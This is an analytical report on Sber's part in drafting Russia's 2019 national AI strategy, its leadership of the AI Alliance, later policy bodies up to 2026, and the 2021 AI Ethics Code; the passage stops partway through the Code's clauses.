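# Sber's role in Russia's national AI strategy, AI Alliance and AI Ethics Code

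## Sber and the drafting of the 2019 national AI strategy

Sber is Russia's largest bank and the successor to the Soviet savings-bank network. Its brand name was Sberbank until 2020. The Russian state holds half of its shares plus one through a sovereign reserve fund, the National Wealth Fund, and the rest trade on the Moscow exchange. Sber helped draft the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence, which President Vladimir Putin approved on 10 October 2019. A month later, Sber and five other organisations founded the AI Alliance, an industry association. Through the Alliance, Sber helped write the Code of Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence, which the first signatories adopted in October 2021.

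Herman Gref has run Sber since November 2007. He came straight from the government, where he had been minister of economic development and trade for seven years. His first deputy, Alexander Vedyakhin, often speaks for the bank on AI. Vedyakhin still held that post in July 2026, when he gave interviews about AI agents at a Chinese industry conference, according to the AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026).

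A bank is an unusual choice to draft a technology strategy, but Sber's transformation under Gref partly explains it. According to *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Petrella, Miller and Cooper, 2020), Sber created an in-house software developer, SberTech, in 2011, which employed 11,500 people by 2020. The bank started a venture fund for financial technology, big data and AI in 2016, and opened the country's largest data-processing centre in 2017. Many Russians credit these investments with turning a sluggish Soviet-era bureaucracy into an efficient company. According to the paper, the Kremlin hoped that ministries and other state-owned firms would follow Sber's example.

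### Three readings of Sber's role

Sber and the government describe a partnership in which companies with expertise help the state. When Putin presented the National Strategy, he called for "a partnership of large companies with the state", according to *Russia Adopts National Strategy for Development of Artificial Intelligence* in the Jamestown Foundation's Eurasia Daily Monitor. Gref similarly said that members of the AI Alliance would pool knowledge and technology, and that both companies and the state would benefit, according to Invest in Regions, a Russian investment site. By November 2020, the trade publication PLUSworld was calling the bank "the federal AI competence center" in *Sberbank presents artificial intelligence development prospects*.

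The claim to expertise has considerable support, though Gref's case for Russian AI rested partly on companies he did not run. In June 2019 he told state television that Russia could rank among the top five nations in the field because it had its own search engine and social networks, which dominated the domestic market (TASS, *Russia may rank among top 5 leaders in Artificial Intellect sphere*, 2019). The search engine belonged to Yandex, the country's biggest technology company, and the leading social networks to Mail.ru Group.

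Petrella and colleagues argue that Yandex did not take the lead because the Kremlin did not trust it. In their view, state-owned firms lead Russian AI policy, ahead of both the government and the private sector, because the Kremlin can count on their loyalty. Yandex was private, had its legal home in the Netherlands, and had Americans on its board whom Putin had hinted were agents of foreign influence. It did not accept a foundation to represent the Kremlin's interests, with two board seats and a veto over large share sales, until November 2019, after the National Strategy was finished. Sber, meanwhile, stood to gain. Besides the National Strategy, it drafted a separate AI "roadmap", a plan of spending by technology. The February 2020 version had a budget of 244 billion roubles (about $3.8 billion). Sber offered to put up 112 billion of this, and almost 55 billion was to go into AI for its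 own business. Petrella and colleagues argue that Gref could present himself as a good corporate citizen while making investments the bank would probably have made anyway.

The argument's evidence about money is stronger than its evidence that politics kept Yandex out. Petrella and colleagues note that Yandex did not even apply to draft a roadmap, and infer that its relationship with the Kremlin stood in the way. But a company might decline to write state planning documents for more ordinary reasons. They also report that Yandex contributed to the National Strategy, so "sidelined" describes its lower rank more than its exclusion.

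Gaaze (2019) offers a darker reading in *How the Kremlin Set Its Sights on Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece published in The Moscow Times that August. It discusses a plan by Sber and the Moscow city government for a platform to test AI on anonymised city data such as payments, fines and health screenings. Gref would sit on the supervising council with the mayor and two senior Kremlin officials, including Sergei Kiriyenko, who managed domestic politics. Gaaze thinks Sber wants to get more out of its customers in a stagnant economy, while the Kremlin wants to know more about voters in time for the 2024 presidential campaign.

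Gaaze infers both motives without documenting either. RUSSOFT's *Moscow city aims to launch experimental platform for AI technologies* (2019) lists mostly municipal uses for the project, such as transport, medical diagnostics, the city's call centre and residents' complaints, but also includes face recognition for security. The article covers the Moscow platform and does not mention the National Strategy, but the two were connected. *Искусственный интеллект* ("Artificial Intelligence"), a deputy economy minister's slides from October 2019 (Tarasenko, 2019), lists an experimental legal regime in Moscow among the results the state wanted by 2024.

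### From the January instruction to the October decree

The Carnegie Endowment's *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) notes that until 2019 Russia was virtually the only large country without an AI strategy. The nearest thing to one was a ten-point plan from a March 2018 conference that the Ministry of Defence held with the Russian Academy of Sciences. The plan, which had no official force, included a national AI centre and the use of AI in war games.

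On 15 January 2019 Putin met the supervisory board of the Agency for Strategic Initiatives, which the government had set up to promote business and social projects. He then issued a list of instructions, which the state news agency TASS reported on 31 January. *Putin Orders Up a National AI Strategy* (Bendett, 2019) quotes the one on AI. The government was to develop "approaches to the national strategy" and submit proposals by 25 February, "with the participation of Sberbank of Russia and other interested organizations". Sber was the only organisation named besides the government, and its role at this stage was to participate in preparing proposals.

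Bendett (2019), in *Russia Racing to Complete National AI Strategy by June 15*, reported that the order for a full strategy came on 27 February, with a deadline of 15 June. Bendett describes several state organisations hurrying to meet the deadline but does not single out Sber. Petrella and colleagues, citing a July 2019 article in the business daily Vedomosti, write that officials gave Sber the job of preparing the document and that Yandex, Mail.ru Group and the oil company Gazprom Neft "reportedly contributed".

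On 30 May Putin held a meeting on AI at School 21, a training centre for programmers that the state and Sber had set up. He called for "technological sovereignty", retraining programmes, more research funding, better protection of intellectual property and flexible legislation, according to Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019). Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov said a federal AI project would cost up to 90 billion roubles over six years and promised to have the project ready by October, as TASS reported in *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019).

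Several of Putin's points reappear in the decree, which names technological sovereignty as a principle and lists the strength of Russian mathematics and the reach of the country's mobile networks as national advantages. The drafters had already been at work for months when he spoke, so the sequence of events doesn't show whether they took these points from him or he was reading out what they had given him.

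*Sneak Preview* (Bendett, 2019) says that Putin ordered Sber that same month to pull together the ideas then in circulation. This is the most direct statement that the president put the bank in charge, but it is a journalist's summary. The TASS and Defense One reports of the 30 May meeting mention no such order.

The June deadline passed. *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy*, a note from CNA, the American research organisation where Bendett worked, already gave the expected date as between June and October. A draft went to Putin over the summer, and Russian news outlets described its contents.

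While the draft was under review, the government formalised its dealings with Sber. An order of 8 July, No. 1484-r, covered an agreement of intent with the bank on developing AI. A second order, of 3 September, covered a parallel agreement with the Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF), a sovereign wealth fund tasked with bringing in investors. Tarasenko's slides give both dates. According to the Russian Ministry of Economic Development's *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the agreement with Sber provided for the bank to prepare a roadmap and the government to approve it. The agreement did not cover the National Strategy itself.

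Putin signed Decree No. 490, with the National Strategy attached, on 10 October 2019.

### What the decree and the National Strategy contain

The one-page decree gave the government until 15 December 2019 to amend the national "Digital Economy" programme and approve a federal project on AI. It also required the government to report to the president on progress every year and to set aside money for the work in each federal budget from 2020 to 2030.

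The attached text, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), has 59 paragraphs. It defines artificial intelligence as a set of technological solutions that can simulate human cognitive functions, including learning by itself and finding solutions without a predetermined algorithm, and that can match or exceed the results of human intellectual work on specific tasks. The set includes infrastructure, software and data-handling services. The definition is broad, but Neznamov (2019), a Sber executive who worked on the strategy, stresses in *Правовые аспекты реализации Национальной стратегии развития искусственного интеллекта до 2030 года*, an article on its legal aspects, that the definition was meant only for this document.

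Seven principles bind everyone who carries out the National Strategy:

- protection of human rights, including the right to work;
- security, which rules out using AI to harm people or organisations on purpose;
- transparency about how AI systems reach their results;
- technological sovereignty, chiefly through a preference for Russian technology;
- close ties between research and the economy;
- thrift, meaning the use of existing policy measures first;
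- support for competition, with a ban on restricting it among Russian AI organisations.

Two of these directly affect Sber's interests. The preference for domestic technology helps Sber as a large domestic supplier, while the ban on restricting competition ought to restrain it.

The strategy set goals for 2024 and 2030. By 2024 Russia was to have many more AI specialists, publications and registered inventions, shared datasets on public platforms, new data centres, and microprocessors as fast and efficient as any in the world. By 2030 Russian developers were to be among the leaders of the global market, data centres were to run on Russian chips, and the shortage of specialists was to have ended. The research agenda includes artificial general intelligence, a system that can solve varied problems as a person does.

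The strategy gives few figures for any of this. In its analysis, CSET criticises the vague metrics and the lack of a budget. Petrella and colleagues say the decree planned to raise Russia's share of the world AI market from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent by 2024, but the decree contains no such figure. The government set its numerical targets in the federal project instead. According to Tarasenko's slides, that project was meant to raise yearly AI patent applications from 245 to 1,000 by 2024, and the number of AI graduates per year from 500 to 2,500, at a cost of about 111 billion roubles.

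CSET also notes that the text does not mention military uses, although the armed forces were pursuing them. That omission fits a possibility raised by Petrella and colleagues, that some Kremlin officials chose Sber to keep the military and the security services from controlling AI investment.

The strategy's clauses on datasets give some support to Gaaze's worry about the state's demand for data. Public platforms were to hold voice, medical, video-surveillance and other data, and Russian public authorities and organisations were to have priority access. CSET contrasts this with an American order of the same year, which opened government data to private developers, whereas the Russian strategy gives the state priority access to data that others may have collected. However, the strategy requires reliable protection of personal data and bars automated decisions that might infringe people's rights.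 It contains nothing about elections or political messaging.

Sber was helping to draft a strategy that would apply to it as a state-controlled company. Paragraph 3 makes the National Strategy a basis for the planning documents of companies with state participation, and paragraph 55 lists those companies among the sources of funding. These provisions may not have been very burdensome for Sber. According to the slides, it planned to spend 120 to 150 billion roubles on AI up to 2024, more than half of it on its own specialists and on its devices and related businesses.

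### The reported draft and the final text

Bendett's article of 10 September 2019 summarises the draft from Russian press coverage. The draft may have contained proposals that the summary omits, so the comparison is best used to trace what happened to the proposals Bendett reports.

| Subject | Draft, according to Bendett | Text of 10 October |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Legal and ethical rules for a person's interaction with AI | Ethical rules for human interaction with AI |
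| Liability | Rules dividing responsibility for damage among owners, developers and data suppliers | No provision |
| Private investment | New tax incentives and partnership tools | Incentives and joint state-investor schemes, with no mention of tax |
| Schools | AI to tailor teaching in at least half of all schools | Tailored teaching as a benefit of AI, with no target |
| Specialists | A free second master's degree, and incomes on a par with the top ten countries | Retraining and "competitive" pay |
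| Health | AI in diagnosis and preventive examinations, and a national bio-bank | The same medical uses, with no bio-bank |
| Personal data | Tools for citizens to manage and anonymise their own data | Protection under existing law, with no such tools |
| Chips | Faster, more efficient processors and support for prototypes | Kept, with parity with foreign chips by 2024 |

The final strategy kept the draft's main headings of research, data, hardware, training and regulation, along with many of its smaller ideas, such as new ways of judging researchers' work and common standards for certifying AI systems. It mostly dropped commitments specific enough to require spending or to fail visibly. For example, the draft's target of having half of Russia's schools use AI to tailor lessons by 2024 would have been much easier to check than the final text's goal of "favorable" conditions for specialists.

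The draft that carried Sber's name included rules on liability for damage caused by AI systems, but the version issued under Putin's name did not. The bank owns and develops AI systems and supplies data for them, so the inclusion of these rules in the draft suggests that it was not writing purely for its own convenience. The rules might still have suited Sber, depending on where they placed the burden. Neznamov's article lists the regulatory measures that "made it into the final version" of the chapter, which suggests that others were dropped, but it does not identify who removed them.

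Bendett found little in the draft about the role of the private sector. In an apparent addition that favoured industry, the final text provides for an association of organisations that develop and introduce AI (paragraph 54). The association has a part in the action plan, in monitoring, and in proposing amendments every three years, which gives business and science a standing role in revising the policy.

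Bendett reports that researchers at the Academy of Sciences also complained that the draft defined artificial intelligence incorrectly and left "data exchange" unclear. The October text defines twelve terms, but "data exchange" is not one of them.

### Did Sber write it?

The strongest evidence shows that Sber took part in the drafting, but not that it was the sole author. The January instruction, which TASS quoted word for word, names the bank as a participant. Andrey Neznamov, who in 2019 was executive director of the Sber centre that processes data for government agencies, wrote in a law journal two months after the decree that he had helped create the National Strategy as a co-developer. He added that the drafters consulted a considerable number of experts, and that his views were not the bank's official position. ICT.Moscow (2020), a city-backed technology site, later called him the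 strategy's co-author.

The Ministry of Economic Development also claimed the work, listing the "formulation and approval" of the National Strategy among its completed tasks for 2019. Tarasenko, one of its deputy ministers, credited "leaders in the field of artificial intelligence", in the plural, with an active part in the writing. The OECD's *National Strategy for AI Development*, an entry in an international register of AI policies, lists the government and the digital ministry as the responsible bodies and omits Sber, but responsibility for a policy is a poor guide to who drafted it. The Agency for Strategic Initiatives provided the occasion for the first instruction, and RDIF's documented role concerns investment, but neither appears in these accounts as a writer of the text.

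The stronger claim, that the state assigned the drafting to Sber, rests on Bendett's report of the May order and on the Vedomosti article behind Petrella and colleagues' account. Both are plausible, and they are consistent with each other and with the government's decision that July to have Sber prepare the roadmap. Petrella and colleagues conclude that "ownership of the document belonged to Sberbank". The record supports this reasonably well if ownership means that the bank wrote the draft and gathered contributions from others, but it does not show that Sber had final say over the text. The draft was with the president over the summer, and it came back without its liability rules, tax incentives and target for schools.

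## The AI Alliance and the steering of policy since 2019

The National Strategy provided for an association of organisations that develop and use AI, and Sber and five partners announced one within a month of the decree. Gref presented the plan on 8 November 2019 at AI Journey, Sber's annual AI conference. The members would be Sber, Yandex, Mail.ru Group, the mobile operator MTS, Gazprom Neft and RDIF. According to TASS's *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO*, Gref named Deputy Prime Minister Akimov as the group's partner in government and the Ministry of Economic Development as the ministry in charge. He invited companies of any size to join.

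### The founding agreement

The founders signed the next day. According to EWDN, a news site on the region's digital industry, citing a report in Vedomosti, the AI Alliance would not be a legal entity. It could carry out projects by setting up companies, investment funds, associations or partnerships with the state. The founders were to agree soon on who would do what.

Some members had already indicated what they would contribute. Mail.ru Group would help put AI into everyday use, including in products for businesses. MTS might provide anonymised data from its 78 million customers. RDIF, which claimed to have attracted at least $2 billion to Russian AI companies, would help such companies grow abroad. Together the members planned to build and test AI components, train specialists, agree on common principles for using data and help write new regulations. That last aim later led to the Alliance's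 work on the Code.

The members planned to use their own resources and seek private investors rather than ask for money from the state budget. However, the state controlled half of the founders (Sber, RDIF and, through its parent company Gazprom, Gazprom Neft), so the Alliance was less independent of the state than its funding plan might suggest.

### How the Alliance works

The loose arrangement of 2019 became a formal association with a registered address in central Moscow, a chief executive and a supervisory board. The association's website, AI Alliance Russia, listed Vedyakhin as the board's chair in 2026. The board approved Valeria Vorobyova as director in March 2025. She holds the federal civil service rank of state counsellor, second class. Other members also have seats on the board. Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director for AI development, sat on it in early 2024, and Artem Petrov,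 who runs the technology arm of the farming group Rusagro, has also served on it.

Smaller groups do much of the Alliance's practical work. In April 2026 the Alliance opened an "industry club" for telecoms and IT companies to agree on a common position on the use of AI in their sector. Rostelecom, the state-controlled telecoms company, chairs it. A separate Alliance commission deals with the Code.

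The Alliance set up its Science Council in February 2024 to bring together researchers' views and recommend ways of supporting their work. According to Skoltech (2024), a Moscow science university, the Alliance chose members from supervisors whose students had published at the world's main AI conferences. Krainov chairs the council, whose seven other members included Alexey Shpilman of Gazprom Neft and three Skoltech professors and researchers, among them the director of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute.

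The Alliance's best-known programme is a ranking of universities by the quality of their AI training, in which employers grade the institutions that train their future staff. According to AI Alliance Russia's *AI Alliance serves as a platform facilitating collaboration between universities and businesses* (2023), the ranking carries out a presidential order of 29 January 2023, which followed the previous autumn's AI Journey. The third edition, in August 2025, covered 203 universities in 68 regions and put five of them in the top group.

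The ranking also supports a forum where companies and universities discuss courses, teacher training and the skills that AI jobs require. When Vedyakhin announced the forum in June 2023, the rector of Gazprom Neft's corporate university wanted two to three times as many good graduates, or about 4,000 more a year. But Krainov said that quality mattered more than numbers and that the best measure was whether graduates found jobs.

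The Alliance also influences school education. In 2026 the education ministry added the Alliance's textbooks for grades 5 to 9, written with the publisher Prosveshchenie, to the list approved for schools. The Alliance also runs contests for young people and helps prepare the national team for the International AI Olympiad, which Russia won in August 2026 with seven gold medals and one bronze.

The Alliance's work on standards matters more directly to companies. At another AI Journey, Vedyakhin announced a library of reference metrics and benchmarks, which are shared tests that let a company compare its machine-learning model with others. The library would draw on datasets that the Alliance collected in one place, according to AI Alliance Russia's *AI Alliance has announced its intentions to focus on the development*. At AI Journey 2025 participants signed a memorandum recognising a common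 method for calculating what AI adds to a company's finances. The Alliance also keeps a library of AI projects that have passed several rounds of checking, and treats inclusion as a mark of quality.

In March 2021, the Alliance announced AI-Hub, an investment platform for start-ups. EWDN's *Russia's AI Alliance launches training programs, contests and an investment platform* describes it as a way for development teams to meet customers and investors, and to enter the member companies' accelerators (short support programmes for young firms). In return, the members would see new projects early. Kirill Bulatov, then the Alliance's director, said that companies that could each invest billions in AI had begun to develop the market together.

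These programmes differ from the founding plan of 2019, when the members talked of building AI components jointly. By 2026 the larger members were developing their own competing families of models, and the Alliance's shared work was mostly in education, measurement and promotion.

### Did MTS leave?

The Alliance grew beyond its founders, mainly by adding companies that use AI in heavy industry, farming and construction. By June 2023 its members included the petrochemicals company Sibur, the fertiliser producer Uralchem, the steelmaker Severstal, the property developer Samolet and the agricultural company Rusagro. T-Technologies, the owner of T-Bank, had joined by July 2026.

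MTS is missing from the June 2023 list and from the one Skoltech gave in February 2024, but it appears in the undated announcement about benchmarks. That announcement uses the name VK for Mail.ru Group, which the company adopted in October 2021, so MTS was still a member then or later.

The evidence does not show that MTS left between then and mid-2023. The 2023 list gives examples of "prominent companies", and Skoltech's ends with "other organizations", so neither is complete and the lists alone cannot date a departure. The Alliance's site also carries a comment by Dmitry Markov, executive director of the subsidiary MTS AI, on the 2024 revision, in a section headed as the views of the Alliance's leaders. In April 2026 MTS took part in the first meeting of the telecoms club. Neither fact proves formal membership, as the club included several operators that the lists do not name, but they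 make a complete break unlikely.

### Whose body is it?

Sber has clear influence in the Alliance. Sber's first deputy chairman heads the Alliance's supervisory board and makes many of its major announcements, often at Sber's conference. The Olympiad team trained on the campus of SberUniversity, the bank's corporate university. In summer 2026 Sber hosted the conference on AI in higher education where the Alliance met rectors and vice-rectors from 65 universities. The Alliance's news page also carries Sber's summary of its research for 2025, with 440 papers and more than 100 patents.

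However, if the Alliance were an instrument of Sber, it would have little reason to let a competitor chair its Science Council. Krainov's post gives Yandex a say in the Alliance's research recommendations, and his board seat gives it a say in the others. Yandex has also gained publicity. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Vedyakhin spoke at length about Yandex's Alice AI models and research laboratory, then praised those of T-Technologies, which competes with Sber in banking (AI Alliance Russia, *Members of the AI Alliance are laying*, 2026). He presented them all as parts of Russia's "sovereign AI", a national supply of models that does not depend on foreign ones.

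VK's gains are harder to identify. It takes part in the university forum, where its vice-president for AI, Andrei Kalinin, called for students to work on real business cases, and it shares any benefit members get from better graduates and access to start-ups. But it holds neither of the posts that give Sber and Yandex their prominence, and Vedyakhin did not single out its models in those remarks.

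The Alliance is best described as a joint body that Sber leads. The other members benefit enough to have their own reasons for taking part, and at least one has real influence. This judgement is weakest on funding, because founders who promise to contribute their own resources may contribute very unequal amounts, and a member that pays most of the costs can have more control than its share of the posts suggests.

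### Gref's place in the government machinery

Sber also had a channel into policy outside the Alliance. Under its July 2019 agreement with the government, the bank was preparing the AI roadmap. According to the Russian Ministry of Economic Development, the roadmap combined the results expected from the federal AI project with the measures that Sber and RDIF would take themselves. It therefore covered both a public programme and the investment plans of two state-controlled organisations. The ministry was to coordinate the work.

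The government created a subcommittee on AI within its commission on digital development by Resolution No. 1500 of 23 November 2019. Gref co-chaired the subcommittee with the economy minister, Maxim Reshetnikov. It considered proposals on AI, coordinated the federal project and helped to carry out the roadmap. It was also responsible for implementing the government's agreements with Sber and RDIF.

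The clearest documented conflict of interest in Sber's role is that Gref, the bank's head, co-chaired the official body overseeing an agreement to which the bank was a party. He could not award the bank favourable terms on his own, because a minister served alongside him and the government had to approve the roadmap. Still, Yandex received no comparable post, although its claim to technical expertise was at least as strong.

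The ministry also planned to rely on Sber for regulation. It was working to open a "center for the fourth industrial revolution" on Sber's platform in 2020 to study foreign experience. The centre's tasks would include preparing regulatory documents on robotics, running pilot projects and proposing how cities might use AI and networked devices to collect data. The ministry promised that the centre would consider the interests of everyone who stood to benefit, although Sber, its host, developed such products itself.

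### The 2024 revision

Putin approved an amended National Strategy by decree in February 2024. The original predated the public release of large language models, and the revision gave much more attention to generative AI. Shpilman noted that the revision focused on improving generative systems and included models designed for particular industries. He cited practical uses such as designing new equipment from a technical specification.

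On the Alliance's site, several company executives described other changes to the strategy. Markov said the revision covers areas including computing infrastructure, research, training and support for Russian developers and start-ups. Svetlana Potapova of Severstal pointed to the shortage of highly qualified specialists, which the revision treats as one of the main challenges. Petrov welcomed the revision's clarification of the principles for developing and using AI, which everyone covered by the strategy must observe. He thought the principles would increase confidence in the technology.

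According to Petrov, the revision also set a target for 95 per cent of priority economic sectors to have a high readiness to introduce AI. This target is fairly soft, since a sector can be ready to use AI without gaining much from it.

Vedyakhin's comment resembles a summary of Sber's position. He said the revision's main point was to use Russia's strengths, including its own language models and its mathematicians, to spread AI through the whole economy. Sber develops such models and would gain from wider adoption, but so would the other firms whose executives praised the text. Supporting a policy is also poor evidence of having written it, and none of the eight executives on the site claims to have helped draft this one. Markov argued that the strategy needed more frequent updates, with business and scientists always involved. An industry association could already propose amendments, so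 his remark suggests that at least one company wanted a firmer guarantee of involvement.

### The Presidential AI Commission

In November 2025 Putin visited Sber's headquarters, where he was briefed on AI for an hour and a half. According to Interfax's *Putin receives detailed information about AI development in Russia, world* (2025), the briefing compared progress across the world and covered the use of AI in public administration and the state of Russia's main developments. He also spoke at AI Journey during the visit. The instructions that followed on 3 January 2026 included a national plan for introducing AI across the economy, social services and government in 2027–2030.

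They also led to the Presidential AI Commission, created in February 2026, which sets strategic approaches to AI and coordinates the making and execution of state policy, according to the Kremlin's report of its first meeting. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential administration, and Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko chaired that meeting on 15 May. Oreshkin had been economy minister when his ministry and Sber worked on the 2019 strategy. Between the commission's creation and its first meeting, Putin held a meeting on AI in the Kremlin with officials and leading IT companies, as Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026) reported in April.

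Participants in the May meeting discussed how to sell Russian AI abroad and reviewed progress on the national plan. They ranked the products of Sber and Yandex among the best in the world. That ranking is generous, since American and Chinese companies make the leading models as of late 2026, but it shows how highly the officials in charge regard the two firms.

Both companies were represented at the second meeting, which Oreshkin and Grigorenko chaired on 15 July. Gref was now one of several business leaders there. Photographs in the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) show him, Tigran Khudaverdyan, an adviser to Yandex's chief executive, and Tatyana Kim, who runs the online marketplace Wildberries. The ministers of finance, industry and digital development also attended.

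### The proposal of November 2026

Putin returned to Sber's headquarters on 26 November 2026 for the eleventh AI Journey, accompanied by President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan (Vedomosti's *Путин и Токаев прибыли на конференцию AI Journey* (2026)). Putin proposed updating the National Strategy and approving a national action plan. He reasoned that leadership in AI would require people and autonomous systems to work together as smoothly as possible, and that management, production and social services would have to change accordingly.

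Press reports attach the year 2036 to this proposal in different ways. Balakirev (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*, a report for the state broadcaster's site Vesti, quotes Putin as proposing to update the strategy "рассчитанную до 2036 года", or "designed to run until 2036". The date therefore applies to the strategy, not the action plan. Read literally, the phrase describes an existing strategy, but the document approved in 2019 has 2030 in its title, and HSE, a Moscow university, also gives 2030 as the strategy's end date. Putin was most likely giving the end date of the new version. Vedomosti's headline, *Путин предложил обновить Нацстратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* (2026), fits this reading, although the summary on the same page gives 2026, which is probably a slip.

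The speech went into some detail on Russian AI models. According to Luan (2026), in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua based on the Kremlin's website, Putin made four demands:

- to digitise large amounts of reliable data and train Russian models on it;
- to give users of every mobile operating system in Russia a page where they can choose an AI model or agent, with Russian ones among the options;
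- to create conditions that speed up the use of Russian models and so encourage investment in them;
- to use AI more widely in research and in national technology projects.

He also called for partnerships between the state and private investors to build data centres and connect them to the grid quickly. On safety, he wanted the law to define what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) may not do without human control.

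Much of this would suit Sber. A choice page on every phone would show Sber's models to customers who now use whatever the manufacturer supplies, though it would also show them Yandex's. The point about agents resembles the "controlled autonomy" that Vedyakhin had been promoting in the Alliance since at least June, but the idea may not have come from Sber, since governments and companies in many countries were discussing limits on agents by then.

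### Has the state taken back the lead?

The formal balance has moved towards the state. In 2019 Gref and a minister co-chaired the main coordinating body, whereas in 2026 a presidential aide and a deputy prime minister chaired a more senior one, which Gref attended alongside a competitor. This weakens the argument by Petrella and colleagues that state-owned firms lead Russian AI policy ahead of the government. Their argument fitted the arrangements of 2019 and 2020 much better.

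The government always kept its power to decide, so "taken back" is too strong. It approved Sber's roadmap and put a ministry in charge of coordinating it, and the president issued both the original strategy and its revision. In 2019 Sber wrote the first draft and held a leading position, which it has since lost, at least in the new commission.

Officials now run the body that coordinates AI policy, but Sber's influence over the agenda has lasted better. The order for the university ranking, the creation of the Presidential AI Commission and the proposal to update the strategy all came out of AI Journey, a conference that Sber organises. The president still chooses to announce AI policy there, after seeing exhibits and briefings at the bank's headquarters. In November 2026 he and Tokayev also watched seven humanoid robots, developed under Sber's lead, dance with six human performers. Few companies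 anywhere have such regular access to the president who signs the policy.

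## What the 2021 Code of Ethics says

The Code of Ethics began with two appeals that President Putin made at Sber's AI Journey conference. On 9 November 2019, the day the AI Alliance's founders signed their agreement, he suggested that companies and the professional community draw up moral rules for interaction between people and AI, according to TASS's *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence*. On 4 December 2020, he spoke about the risks of AI and the importance of a moral and ethical code, according to CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020). He wanted the professional community and business to help shape the code.

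Sber, Yandex and the software firm ABBYY already had their own AI ethics rules. The business daily Kommersant (2021) reported that the state had provided for a national code in the National Strategy and the federal AI project. Companies could choose whether to sign the Code.

### Drafting and signing

Accounts differ slightly on who wrote the Code. TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia* names the AI Alliance, the government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development as joint authors. The AI Alliance says it developed the Code itself, with support from those two bodies and the presidential administration. HSE University says its experts took part.

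Vedyakhin said at the signing that Sber had "considerably contributed" to the code. The Sber employee most closely linked to the text is Andrey Neznamov, who had helped draft the National Strategy. He was managing director of Sber's centre for AI regulation and headed the Alliance's working group on regulation, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Federation Council* (2021). He was therefore probably a leading drafter, though no account credits him with particular clauses.

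The Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, held a round table on the draft in September 2021. Irina Rukavishnikova, a senior senator on its constitutional committee, said that a code would not be enough and that its principles should develop into legal norms. The Civic Chamber, a consultative body for civil society, also discussed the draft. Alexander Krainov of Yandex argued there that the industry needed "restraining mechanisms" because AI systems reach millions of people, which magnifies every error (quoted in the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Civic Chamber*).

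Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said that more than 500 experts had taken part in the consultation and made over 300 proposals, according to TASS's *Over 100 organizations will sign Code on AI ethics* (2021). The Alliance later put the number of experts at more than 1,000. Neither figure shows how much the consultation changed the Code. The draft and final text differ on openness. Neznamov told the Civic Chamber that information about AI should cover "successes and failures in application", whereas the corresponding principle in the signed text covers capabilities and risks. A chart in Kommersant still had the wording about failures a month after the signing, so he may have been quoting a short version that circulated alongside the full one.

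The first signatories adopted the Code on 26 October 2021 at a forum in Moscow called "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust". Chernyshenko attended, as did Sergei Kiriyenko of the presidential administration. All six founders of the Alliance signed. So did Rostelecom, the nuclear corporation Rosatom, the security software company InfoWatch, the property site Cian and the Skolkovo innovation foundation. HSE also lists universities and research institutes as signatories, including HSE itself, ITMO, MGIMO and the Kurchatov Institute.

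### Scope

The Code covers the creation, introduction and use of AI at every stage, with three limits. One is that it applies only to systems used "exclusively" for civil purposes. Read literally, this excludes systems with both civil and military users.

The Code also applies only to matters that Russian law and technical regulations do not yet cover, so it covers less as the state legislates. *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) describes a law of July 2023 that requires websites to disclose their use of recommendation algorithms. That law, rather than the Code, now governs such disclosure. Two clauses fit awkwardly with this limit because they only require compliance with existing law, in general (1.3) and on personal data (2.6).

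The third limit is territorial. The Code calls those who take part in an AI system's life cycle "AI Actors". Foreign persons count if the system operates in Russia or affects people there, so a foreign company that sells an AI service to Russian customers is an AI Actor. The term also covers customers, data suppliers, testers and the officials who write AI rules. But being an AI Actor creates no duty by itself, since only those who join the Code agree to follow it.

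### The six principles and their force

The first part of the Code groups its rules of conduct under six principles:

1. The main priority in developing AI is to protect the interests and rights of people.
2. Those who create and use AI must be conscious of their responsibility.
3. Humans always bear responsibility for the consequences of using AI.
4. AI should serve its intended purpose, and organisations should introduce it where it will benefit people.
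5. The interests of developing AI stand above the interests of competition.
6. Information about AI's development, capabilities and risks should be as open and truthful as possible.

The strength of each rule depends on its verb. The English version of October 2021, the AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, uses "must", "should" and "are encouraged to". The Russian text mostly uses *dolzhny*, the usual word for "must", and *rekomenduyetsya*, "it is recommended". The translators rendered *dolzhny* as "must" in some clauses and "should" in others, which makes several rules look weaker in English than they are in Russian. Clause 3.1, on the duty of human supervision, uses *sleduyet*, a true Russian "should".

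In the Russian text, AI Actors "must" obey the law, protect data, use systems for their stated purpose, refuse to use AI to cause harm and guard against intentional discrimination. The Code only recommends that they test for other discrimination, assess risks and tell users about AI. Every rule under principles 5 and 6 is also a recommendation, including the one on giving users truthful information. The Code tends to use the weaker verb where a rule would cost a company money or expose its methods. Even "must" has limited force, because the Code describes all its contents as recommendations.

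### The clauses that matter most

**Discrimination (1.4).** AI Actors must take measures to ensure that their algorithms and data do not lead to intentional discrimination. The clause also recommends tools to detect and prevent discrimination in general, on grounds such as race, sex, religion, political views or age. It does not count different rules for different groups of users as discrimination if the AI Actor explicitly announces them, even when the groups are based on such traits.

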